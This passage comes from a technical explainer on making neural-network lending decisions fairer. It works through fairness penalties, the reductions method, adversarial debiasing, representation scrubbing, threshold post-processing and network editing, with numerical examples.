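The engineer has to train several networks with different values of λ and measure each one's decisions on held-out data, because no formula predicts how large a gap a given λ will leave. Liu and colleagues searched values from one-millionth to 150. On Adult, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but doubling it to 0.1 made fairness worse. Kernel penalties also require a choice of kernel width, and they compare every pair of people in the batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the number of comparisons.

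A penalty does not guarantee that the finished network's decisions will be fair. It may fall almost to zero while approval rates still differ, as in the example with equal means, or while a gap it does not target grows. It is also zero for a network that gives everyone the same score, so the engineer should check whether scores have bunched together. Han and colleagues found that on tabular and image data, fairness measures varied more during training than accuracy did, so the result can depend on when training stops. They got stable results by reducing the step size on a fixed schedule and stopping once it fell below 0.00001.

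### Setting a limit instead of a weight

An organisation usually knows how large a gap it will tolerate, but not what λ should be. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) lets it set the limit directly. For demographic parity, the task is to find the most accurate classifier for which every group's approval rate is within ε of the overall rate. Two groups' approval rates can therefore differ from each other by more than ε. With two groups of equal size and ε = 0.01, they can differ by up to two percentage points.

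The method turns this into a game between two algorithms. One is the learner, which trains classifiers. The other sets multipliers λ_k, which are fines for breaking each constraint k. Both act on the same quantity,

L = error + Σ λ_k × (g_k − ε),

where g_k is how far a group's approval rate lies above or below the overall rate. The learner tries to make L small and the multipliers try to make it large. If a constraint is broken, its multiplier grows, and the next classifier has more reason to respect it.

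Each round goes as follows. The learner trains a classifier under the current fines. The second algorithm measures how far that classifier breaks each constraint and raises or lowers the fines exponentially, keeping their total below a cap B. The fines then become costs for each training record. Suppose the groups are equally large and group A's approval rate is too high. The fines might add 0.1 to the cost of approving anyone in A and subtract 0.1 from the cost of approving anyone in B. If an ordinary mistake costs 1, the next training run gives the records these weights:

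| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Agarwal and colleagues call the method a reduction because it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training runs. Any training procedure that accepts weighted records can serve as the learner.

The effect on applicants depends on whether the network takes group membership as an input. If it does, these costs amount to a threshold of 0.55 on the chance of repayment for group A and 0.45 for group B. If it does not, the threshold depends on how strongly a person's features suggest each group. Someone whose features indicate group A with 80% probability faces an average extra cost of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, and so a threshold of 0.53, even if they belong to group B. The method thus benefits people who resemble a group, which is the problem Lipton and colleagues described.

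The game ends when neither side could gain more than a chosen amount ν by changing its move. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision, so the same applicant could be refused one day and approved the next. If that is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of fines and keeping the single best classifier. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it has three and six dimensions respectively, which they consider impractical.

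### What the reductions method guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the randomised classifier is nearly as accurate as the most accurate fair one, and that it nearly satisfies the constraints on new data. For demographic parity, the remaining violation typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so halving it requires four times as many members. For equalised odds, it depends on the number of people in each group with each outcome, such as the members of group B who defaulted.

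The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, and training a neural network rarely achieves that. The experiments used logistic regression and decision trees, which are much quicker to train than networks. With a network, each round may be a complete training run, so time is an obstacle. The cap B alone can leave a violation of about 1/B, so a guarantee to within one percentage point needs B of about 100. With two groups and ν = 0.01, the proof's upper bound is then 2.6 billion rounds. This is a worst case, and the algorithm stops as soon as it detects convergence. But a team that trains a network for a few dozen rounds cannot claim the guarantee without checking that the game has converged.

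The method cannot enforce predictive parity or calibration, because those criteria compare people who received the same decision or score, and the set of people being compared changes with the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the guarantee is meaningless when a team imposes criteria that contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to several compatible constraints at once and to more than two classes, with a similar proof of convergence.

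Besides ε, the engineer has to choose B, ν and how quickly the fines respond. If the fines stay at the cap while a constraint is still broken, the cap is too low or the learner cannot find a classifier that meets the limit. If a constraint holds in training but not on held-out data, the likely cause is overfitting.

### Training against an adversary

Penalties and constraints use a fixed formula for unfairness. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict each person's group from the first network's score. In the batch of four, the adversary could identify every person's group by assigning everyone who scores above 0.55 to group A. The first network, the predictor, learns to predict repayment while making group membership harder for the adversary to predict.

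The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion:

- For demographic parity, it sees only the score. If the score is no help in guessing the group, approval rates must be equal at every threshold.
- For equalised odds, it sees the score and the true outcome. It can already use the outcome to guess the group, so the score helps only if it reveals something more.
- For equal opportunity, it sees the score but trains only on people who repaid.

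Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights. At each step, the adversary adjusts its own weights to reduce L_A. The predictor moves its weights a small distance against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term improves predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that would also change the adversary's loss, and the third actively makes the adversary worse, with strength α.

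Suppose the predictor has two weights, with gradients ∇L_P = (1, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). Ordinary training would lower both weights, and lowering the first would help the adversary. The projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A is (1, 0), so the combined expression is (−α, 1). The predictor therefore lowers the second weight, which improves its predictions, and raises the first, which hurts the adversary.

In a simulated example, Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor the protected attribute and a feature u that was on average one unit higher in one group. After ordinary training, the predictor raised that group's scores for membership as well as for higher u. After adversarial training, it lowered the group's scores for membership by about as much as the group's higher u raised them. This achieves parity by giving people with the same u different scores depending on their group. A lender that is not allowed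 to do this has to leave the attribute out of the predictor's inputs, though the adversary still needs it as a label during training.

### Why adversarial training can oscillate

The two networks learn at the same time, so each must keep adjusting to changes in the other. If group A has the higher scores, the adversary learns to associate high scores with A. The predictor then lowers A's scores, perhaps below B's. If that happens, the adversary learns to associate high scores with B, and the predictor raises A's scores again.

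Training a predictor against an adversary may not converge, even in a very small model. Suppose the adversary has one weight, u, and the predictor has one weight, w. The adversary's loss is u × w, and the fair solution is u = w = 0. With step size η, the adversary changes u by −ηw while the predictor changes w by +ηu. Each step multiplies u² + w² by 1 + η², so the weights spiral away from the solution. With η = 0.1, they are 64% further from it after 100 steps.

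Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor meets the chosen criterion if both networks converge and the adversary, though as good as possible, does no better than it would without the score. The proof assumes convergence without giving a way to achieve it. They acknowledge that their other assumptions, about the shape of the adversary's loss, fail for most neural networks. The guarantee also covers only relationships the adversary can detect, so an adversary that can detect only linear relationships rules out only those.

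The method takes a lot of tuning in practice, because the engineer has to choose α, both networks' step sizes and the adversary's design. Zhang and colleagues used a simple logistic regression as the predictor on Adult, but their first attempts still got stuck, often closer to demographic parity than to the equalised odds they wanted. They fixed this by increasing α as the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the predictor's step size faster than α grew.

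Accuracy then fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women came within about one percentage point of each other. Much of this narrowing came from worse results for men. The share of high-income men the network missed rose from 37% to 43%, while the share for women stayed at about 45%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men.

Later work found similar difficulties. Han and colleagues could adjust the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in most in-processing methods by changing one weight, but adversarial debiasing gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) describes adversarial methods for language models as often unstable and only partly effective, and proposes using several adversaries that must learn different features.

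Losses that swing back and forth during training are a clear warning. An adversary that performs at chance level is harder to interpret, because it may be too weak or too badly trained to find a difference that exists. The engineer should measure the predictor's decisions directly and train a new adversary after the predictor has finished training.

### Giving each group its own output head

*A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, domain-independent training, which changes the network's structure. All groups share the layers that extract features, but each group has its own final layer, or head. If most training records from group A show repayment and most from group B show default, a single head can reduce its errors by recognising the group, but a head trained on only one group cannot.

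Each head learns from fewer records than a single shared head would. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the head for a group that makes up 3% of them has 300 examples. Sharing the earlier layers reduces this problem, but a small group's head can still overfit, making its accuracy much lower on that group's held-out records than on its training records.

The engineer also has to decide which head scores a new applicant. Using the head for the applicant's own group requires the protected attribute at decision time, and two people with identical features can then get different scores. Averaging the heads avoids both problems but loses some of the benefit of separate heads.

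Using a separate head for each group does not guarantee that a network will satisfy any group fairness measure. Separate heads are best suited to a network that performs worse for some groups, which is the first of the two problems that Li and colleagues distinguish. If the groups' repayment rates differ, accurate heads will reproduce that difference in their predictions, so a team that wants demographic parity also needs a penalty or constraint.

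### Hiding the protected attribute inside the network

Some methods train the network to remove information about the group before its final layers. The earlier layers, called the encoder, turn each person's record into a list of numbers called the representation. A classifier called the adversary is trained to recover the protected attribute from the representation, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. If no classifier could recover the attribute, any decision based only on the representation would satisfy demographic parity, which would be useful to an organisation that wants to use one encoder for several tasks.

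Many implementations use a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ during backpropagation. The adversary therefore learns to predict the protected attribute, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make that prediction harder.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic attributes from a network's representation. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment or whether the message mentioned another user. The demographic groups were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. After adversarial training, they fixed the encoder and trained a new classifier to recover the writer's race, gender or age from the representation. In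 the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49%, which suggested that the attribute was gone. But the new classifier, with the same design and data, reached 56%, and it reached 59.7% on messages that the encoder had never seen.

| Task and hidden attribute | Recovery without adversarial training | Recovery after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
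| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The encoder had probably learned to evade one particular adversary, which was always adjusting to an earlier version of the encoder. The fresh classifier was trained on an encoder that no longer changed. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all reduced the leak, but none removed it completely. With weights above 5, the main task stopped working. Race was especially hard because the dataset's race labels were predictions based partly on the words in each message.

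If two groups are equally large and the best possible classifier recovers group membership from the representation with accuracy a, then approval rates based on that representation can differ between the groups by at most 2a − 1. At 56% accuracy, the gap could be up to 12 percentage points, and at 59.7%, up to 19. The gap could be larger than these figures because a tested classifier may not be the best possible one.

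More recent methods have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on the Adult dataset and on pictures of digits whose coloured backgrounds stood in for a protected attribute. New classifiers trained on the fixed representations could still recover the attribute, in many cases better than from networks without mitigation, even though the mitigated networks' decisions were fairer. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the decisions became fairer mainly because of loss functions that balanced the groups. A method that split the representation into a sensitive part and a supposedly clean part was less successful at removing the attribute than methods that treated the representation as a whole.

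Whether such a leak matters depends on how the representation is used. Parikh and colleagues argued that a recoverable attribute does not prove unfairness, and Reddy and colleagues' results support this. If a team uses the representation only to make loan decisions, it should judge those decisions. If it shares the representation with others, the leak is more serious, since a later classifier may use information about the protected attribute that the first one ignored. The engineer has to tune λ and the adversary's size, and needs the protected attribute for the training records and for a separate set used to test whether it can be recovered.

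### Why fairness in training can disappear on new data

All these methods measure unfairness on the training data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, point out that a classifier can overfit a fairness constraint just as it can overfit the training labels. Training selects weights that make the gap small on one sample, and some of that reduction is due to chance features of the sample.

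The problem is worse in a network large enough to memorise its training data. Such a network gives every past borrower who repaid a score near 1 and every defaulter a score near 0. The true positive rate is then 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups, so equalised odds holds on the training data. A penalty on the gap between groups in either rate is zero and its gradient vanishes, so it has no further effect on training. The network may still make far more mistakes about one group than the other when it scores new applicants, whose outcomes it has not memorised.

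In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that applies the maximum mean discrepancy to different groups' scores, comparing examples with the same true outcome. They trained networks of increasing size on CelebA, to recognise blond hair equally well in men and women, and on pictures of birds, with the background as the protected attribute. MinDiff narrowed the gap between groups in small networks but had almost no effect once a network could fit its training data perfectly.

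This mechanism does not apply to demographic parity. If repayment rates differ between groups, a network that memorised every outcome would still approve the groups at different rates, so the penalty would stay active. A large network can still overfit to demographic parity by adjusting individual scores in the training data in ways that do not generalise to other people.

The remedy for a penalty that switches off is to stop the network from fitting its data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues got fairer large networks by ending training early, by penalising large weights, and by "flooding". Flooding replaces the prediction loss L with

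|L − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number. While L is above b, training proceeds as usual. If L falls below b, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up, so some errors remain for the fairness penalty to act on. Early stopping worked best on the birds and flooding on CelebA. With these remedies, large networks became fairer than small ones.

Scarce group labels cause a similar failure. *FRAPPE* (2023) used all of Adult's training records for prediction but kept the protected attribute for only one in a thousand. The MinDiff penalty soon vanished on those few records, while the gap in false positive rates on test data kept growing. With plentiful labels, the gap was small on both training and test data. A team that records the protected attribute for only a small sample of its customers should therefore not trust a penalty of zero.

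Cotter and colleagues address this problem by splitting the data. As in the reductions method, one algorithm trains the classifier and another sets the penalties for violating the fairness constraint, but the second uses held-out records, so a penalty rises when the classifier violates the constraint on new people. Because there are only a few penalties, they are much harder to overfit than the network's many weights. They prove a limit on the constraint violation that does not grow with the size of the network, but the proof assumes that the network's training results already carry over reasonably well to new data. The simplified versions they tested have no guarantee but did improve fairness on new data.

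A network that has memorised its training set needs flooding, early stopping or a penalty on large weights as well as split data. With split data alone, the fines would rise, but the network would still show no violation on its own training records, so training would have nothing to correct. For data in which some groups or outcomes are rare, *FIFA* (2022) offers a modified training loss that can be combined with the reductions method, and reports better fairness on new data than the reductions method with the standard loss.

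A team can catch these failures by plotting the chosen gap on both training and held-out data as training proceeds. If the training gap falls while the held-out gap stays level or rises, the constraint is not generalizing to new data. Records used to choose λ, set fines or decide when to stop can no longer give an unbiased measurement, so the final measurement needs a separate set. That set must also be large enough, because with only 40 creditworthy members of group B, a measured true positive rate of 0.8 is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 2 points takes more than 1,500 of them.

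## Adjusting decisions after training

The simplest post-processing methods leave the trained network unchanged and adjust only how the lender turns the network's output into decisions. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor, because each decision depends only on the network's output and the applicant's group. Setting one up requires the network's outputs for past applicants, along with their groups and outcomes, but not their features. Totals for each group are enough.

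### A separate threshold for each group

In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, group A's scores ran from 0.2 to 1 and group B's from 0 to 0.8. Suppose each score is the applicant's true chance of repaying and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The most accurate cut-offs for three targets are then as follows.

| Target | Cut-offs (A, B) | Approval rates (A, B) | True positive rates (A, B) | Accuracy |
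|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 63%, 38% | 0.78, 0.61 | 71.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.56, 0.43 | 55%, 46% | 0.71, 0.71 | 70.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 0.67, 0.75 | 70.0% |

To find the cut-offs for equal opportunity, the lender picks a true positive rate and, using only past applicants who repaid, finds the cut-off in each group that would approve that share of them. It then counts the errors that the two cut-offs would cause, repeats this for other rates, and keeps the pair with the fewest errors. For demographic parity, it does the same with approval rates, using all past applicants.

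Accuracy falls very little in this example because the decisions change only for people who score between 0.4 and 0.6, who are about as likely to repay as not. The loss is greater when the groups' scores are further apart or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as in the credit-score study described earlier.

Under demographic parity, creditworthy people in group B have a better chance of a loan here than those in group A, whereas equal opportunity would make their chances equal. Hardt and colleagues saw the same reversal in US credit scores. Black applicants who would not default were much less likely than others to qualify under a single cut-off, but more likely under demographic parity.

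Separate cut-offs openly treat the groups differently, which the US rules on lending and employment described earlier largely forbid.

### Changing decisions near the threshold

A classifier with a reject option leaves a case undecided when its prediction is too uncertain. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, use those cases to correct discrimination. A lender using their method chooses a band of predicted probabilities from 0.5 − η to 0.5 + η. Inside the band, the lender approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the other group. Outside the band, it follows the network's decisions.

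The argument for this rule relies on a model of how past decisions became biased. In this model, a loan officer honestly judges an applicant's merit, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount b because of the applicant's group. If b is 0.1, an applicant from the disadvantaged group with a merit of 0.55 drops to 0.45 and is refused the loan, while one with a merit of 0.9 drops to 0.8 and still gets it. This bias changes decisions only near the boundary, so the method selects people to compensate from that region.

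With two groups, the rule is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold, with the two thresholds equally far from 0.5. Setting η to 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as in the demographic-parity row of the table. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, varies the centre of the band as well as its width. By default, it tests 100 centres and 50 widths, with a target gap of at most 5 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

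The width of the band is hard to justify independently. Kamiran and colleagues suggest asking an expert or estimating η from data free of discrimination, which a lender worried about its own records is unlikely to have. In practice the lender will probably widen the band until the gap closes, and then the explanation about biased loan officers no longer determines who benefits. That explanation also leaves out bias that acts earlier, for instance on wages, which can push people well below the cut-off. And if a network's scores bunch near 0 and 1, as they do when it is overconfident, the band may contain very few people.

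Closing the whole gap may also be the wrong aim. Kamiran and colleagues separate the part of a gap that a legitimate factor explains from the rest, with university admissions as their example. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men apply for medicine, which admits 20% of applicants of either sex, while everyone else applies to programmes that admit 60%. The university then admits 32% of women and 48% of men. The explained part of the gap is the difference in where the sexes apply, multiplied by each programme's admission rate:

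(0.3 − 0.7) × 0.2 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.16.

This accounts for all 16 points, so widening the band until the overall rates match would favour women over men within each programme. Kamiran and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to decide which factors count as legitimate.

They also offer two other ways to pick the uncertain cases. The first is to train several classifiers and pick the people for whom their predictions differ. The second adds situation testing, a procedure from discrimination law that compares a person's treatment with that of similar people from the other group.

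### Equalised odds when only yes/no decisions are available

Equalised odds is harder to reach than equal opportunity because two rates have to match at once. Hardt and colleagues treat this geometrically, plotting each group as a point with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equalised odds holds when the points coincide.

In the first lending example, the network's decisions put group A at (0.2, 0.8) and group B at (0.1, 0.6). If the vendor discloses only these decisions and not the scores, the lender can still move each point by overruling some decisions at random. Approving nobody moves a group to (0, 0), approving everybody moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every decision moves group A to (0.8, 0.2). By choosing randomly among these three policies and the network's own decisions, the lender can move group A to any point inside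 the four-sided figure with those corners. Group B has a similar figure, and the lender can move both groups to any point that lies in both figures.

The best common point has a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.156. For group A, it lies on the line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), which the lender travels by keeping a share q of the approvals and withdrawing the rest. For group B, it lies on the line from (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1), which the lender travels by reversing a share r of the refusals. The lines meet where

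0.8q = 0.6 + 0.4r and 0.2q = 0.1 + 0.9r,

so q is 0.781 and r is 0.0625. Moving the common point further up group B's line would add 9 points to the false positive rate for every 4 points of true positive rate. Moving it down group A's line would lose 4 points of true positive rate for every point of false positive rate saved. With as many creditworthy applicants as not, and both mistakes equally bad, neither move is worthwhile.

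The lender therefore withdraws about 12 of group A's 56 approvals and reverses about 4 of group B's 70 refusals, choosing the people by lottery. The average results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 56 → 43.8 | 30 → 34.4 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 → 37.5 | 24 → 25 |
| Approved among those who would not | 8 → 6.3 | 6 → 9.4 |

Overall accuracy falls from 79% to 73%. Equalised odds now holds exactly, but mostly through levelling down. Only one more creditworthy person in group B gets a loan, while 10 or 11 in group A lose theirs. The lottery also cannot exempt the strongest applicants in group A, because there are no scores for ranking the 56 approvals.

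If the lender aims only for equal opportunity, the most accurate solution achieves it entirely by levelling down. It leaves group B's decisions unchanged and withdraws 14 of group A's approvals, which lowers A's true positive rate to 0.6. The lender could instead raise group B's rate to 0.8, but it would have to approve 35 of the group B applicants it refused, half of the total, and 27 of them would not repay. Accuracy would be 69.5%, compared with 74% for the first solution. A lender that wants to rule out levelling down has to set a minimum true positive rate or a higher penalty for refusing creditworthy people.

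The calculation has four unknowns, which are the probabilities of approval in each group when the original prediction is yes and when it is no. The expected loss from errors and the two equalised-odds conditions are all linear in these unknowns, so standard linear-programming software solves the problem quickly.

### Equalised odds when scores are available

Scores give the lender more options. As the lender lowers a group's cut-off from 1 to 0, the group's false and true positive rates move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along a path called the ROC curve. If the two groups' curves cross, the lender can bring both groups to the crossing point with a fixed cut-off for each, without a lottery. In the example with evenly spread scores, the curves cross at a true positive rate of 0.71 and a false positive rate of 0.29, which the lender reaches with cut-offs of about 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B.

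The groups' ROC curves may cross only at a poor compromise between the two error rates, or may not cross at all except at their ends. With three or more groups, the curves are unlikely to share a crossing. The lender then has to make some decisions at random for the groups that the network predicts better. Each of those groups gets two cut-offs. The lender approves every applicant above the higher cut-off, rejects every applicant below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability p.

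Suppose the lender randomly applies a cut-off of 0.4 or 0.7 to each applicant in group A, each with probability 0.5. Averaging the results of the two cut-offs gives a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.35. A single cut-off of 0.57 would give the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of 0.29. By choosing at random, the lender deliberately makes less accurate decisions about group A so that its error rates match those of a group with a lower ROC curve.

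Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting an ideal score in this way can produce the best possible equalised-odds classifier. The ideal score is the true chance of repayment given the applicant's features and group. They also show that if an imperfect score's true and false positive rates stay within 0.01 of the ideal score's at every cut-off, in both groups, the extra loss is at most 0.028, on a scale where the loss from each mistake is at most 1. These results are less reassuring for a network trained without the protected attribute, because its score may be far from the ideal.

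Hardt and colleagues also argue that the method improves lenders' incentives. A lender that must serve every group as poorly as the worst-served one has a reason to collect better data about that group. They describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the lender. In their credit-score study, though, applicants bore some of that burden, because equalised odds made it slightly harder for people of any race who would not default to get loans. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting decisions only once that is no longer possible.

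### Smoothing the lottery

The two-threshold lottery can treat very similar people very differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the same US credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

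The available chances of approval also differed by race. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get at any score, and no black applicant could get the 50% chance. Small and colleagues call this a failure of equalised individual odds, which requires every chance of approval available to one group to be available to the others at some score. The criterion is weak because it can be met even if few people in a group have that score. Giving applicants certain approval or certain refusal instead of a 97.2% chance also does not obviously wrong them. The jump between 24.5 and 25 is more serious because it violates individual fairness within a single group.

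Their remedy replaces the fixed probability between the two cut-offs with a curve that rises continuously from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one. The simplest version consists of two straight lines. If the cut-offs are t₀ and t₁, the lines meet at

τ = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀),

where the chance of approval is p. This choice of τ keeps the average chance across the interval at p. With cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 and p = 0.5, an applicant scoring 0.45 has a 25% chance and one scoring 0.55 has a 75% chance. Two applicants whose scores differ by 0.01 now have chances that differ by at most 5 percentage points, where the fixed lottery could separate them by 50.

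The curve's steepest slope is the constant L in the individual-fairness bound, now applied to approval chances and scores. L is always finite but can be large. If p is 0.8 with the same cut-offs, the lines meet at 0.44, and below that point the approval chance rises by 20 percentage points for every 0.01 of score. As p approaches 0 or 1, the curve turns back into a step. Small and colleagues also tried smoother curves with two, three and four powers of the score. The fourth-power version had the gentlest slopes, but it rises steadily only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

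A lender who replaces the fixed chance in an existing lottery with a curve has to choose new cut-offs and a new p for each curve. With the old settings, the average chance stays the same only if applicants are spread evenly between the cut-offs, and in real data the change shifts both error rates. Small and colleagues chose new settings for the credit data, and equalised odds still held almost exactly. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Depending on the curve, the white applicant scoring 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one scoring 25.

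The remedy leaves several problems in place:

- Approval in the middle range still depends on luck, so two applicants with the same score and group can get different answers.
- The slopes differ by race. With the straight-line version, one extra point of credit score added at most 4 percentage points to a white applicant's chance, 15 to an Asian applicant's and 22 to a black applicant's.
- The guarantee does not cover comparisons between groups, because Small and colleagues assume that people from different groups are never similar. A black and a white applicant with identical finances can still have different chances.
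- The curves limit how quickly chances change with the score. If the network gives similar people very different scores, they do not help.

The method of Small and colleagues does no smoothing for the group whom the network predicts worst, so that group still faces a sudden jump in probability at the cut-off. In their loan test, Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they needed no lottery and kept a single cut-off of 30. A Hispanic applicant scoring just below 30 is certain to be refused, while one scoring 30 is certain to get a loan. Because the only probabilities available to this group are 0 and 1, equalised individual odds fails between Hispanic applicants and everyone else. In a second test, on the COMPAS scores, African-American men were the group left with a single cut-off.

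A lender with only yes/no decisions cannot rank applicants within the lottery, so in the worked example every approved applicant in group A faces the same 22% risk of losing the loan.

### When group labels are missing or wrong

Every method described so far needs the protected attribute both to fit the adjustment and to apply it to each new applicant. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens if the records used for fitting contain wrong group labels but the lender knows each new applicant's true group.

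Suppose a fifth of the lender's past applicants, chosen at random, have the wrong group on file. These errors mix the groups and make them look more alike, so the gap in true positive rates appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.2. The equalised-odds method then withdraws 7 or 8 of group A's approvals instead of 12. When the lender applies the result to people's true groups, the gap in true positive rates falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Accuracy is about 76%, higher than after the full correction, because the lender has corrected less.

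Awasthi and colleagues prove that such errors never make either gap larger than it was under the original network if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, a wrong label must be unrelated to the network's decision. Second, among people with the same outcome, the two groups' shares of wrong labels must total no more than 1. The second condition is easy to meet, since labels that are right more often than not in both groups satisfy it.

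The first condition is more likely to fail. It is plausible when someone guesses gender from height and the network judges job applicants by their grades, but doubtful when a lender guesses race from addresses and the network also uses addresses. Awasthi and colleagues give examples in which a moderate violation leaves the adjusted decisions less fair than the original ones, and they advise against using the method if either condition is likely to fail.

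If the lender cannot ask new applicants for their group, or may not use the answer, it can use an estimated probability of membership instead. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the most accurate fair rule based on such probabilities, including for decisions with more than two possible outcomes. For demographic parity with two outcomes, the probability determines where each applicant's cut-off falls between the groups' cut-offs, much as it does in the reductions method. The lender still needs records labelled by group to estimate the probabilities.

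A second approach trains a small additional model to correct the network's scores. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, train this adjuster to stay close to the original scores while making an adversary worse at guessing the group. Training it requires applicants' features but not their true outcomes, so a lender can use recent applicants whose loans are not yet due. On three standard datasets, the adjuster balanced fairness and accuracy as well as adversarial training did. Like adversarial training, it relies on an adversary, so the engineer has to watch for the same oscillation.

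### Fitting and running the thresholds

Even with correct labels, an adjustment can fail if the lender fits it on the same records that trained the model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that the documented examples for ThresholdOptimizer, the group-threshold tool in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, do this. In a test on student grades, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had memorised its training records completely, so its scores for them were a poor guide to how it would score new students. The adjustment widened the gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 0.24 to 0.36. When the thresholds were chosen on a held-out quarter of the training records, the gap fell to 0.01.

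A large neural network that has memorised its training data can fail in the same way. Holding records back to set the thresholds leaves less data for training and means each threshold is based on fewer people. For two types of model that had not memorised their data, thresholds set on held-out records closed less of the gap than ordinary thresholds.

Small groups cause problems for both fitting and measurement. The COMPAS test data in the same study contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The usual measure compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so one person's result can determine it. For one model, adjustment appeared to widen the gap in positive predictions from 0.55 to 0.71, but among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the gap narrowed from 0.39 to 0.19.

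Leaving small groups out makes the measurement more stable, but it provides no evidence that the thresholds treat people in those groups fairly. A team can report results for these groups separately, with their uncertainty, or collect more records before giving each group its own threshold.

ThresholdOptimizer draws random numbers whenever it makes decisions, and it has its own setting for the seed, the starting value that determines those numbers. The study had fixed the seed for all its underlying models but not for ThresholdOptimizer, and otherwise identical runs gave different results.

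Fixing the random seed makes an audit repeatable. But if the program restarts with the same seed for every batch, the first applicant in each file always gets the same draw, so the outcome of the lottery depends arbitrarily on the order of the file. It is safer to draw one number per application, store it with the decision, and reuse it if the same person applies again with the same details. An auditor can then check whether a refusal came from the network's score or from the draw.

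## Editing a trained network to reduce group gaps

A lender that has a network's weights, and not just its scores, can edit the network itself. Editing usually takes far less computation than training a new network, and most of the methods below keep a single cut-off for all applicants.

### Fine-tuning on a small labelled set

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network, usually on a smaller set of records. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, made an early case for using it to reduce unfairness. Many organisations start from a large network that someone else trained, so they have the weights but cannot repeat the original training. The method needs those weights, plus held-out records with true outcomes and the protected attribute.

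Each candidate network gets a score equal to its accuracy if the gap between groups is below a limit, here 5 percentage points, and zero otherwise. Savani and colleagues tried three ways of finding a network with a high score:

- Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, picks the best threshold for the result, and keeps the best of many attempts.
- Layer-wise optimisation changes one layer at a time, using a separate model to predict which new weights are worth trying.
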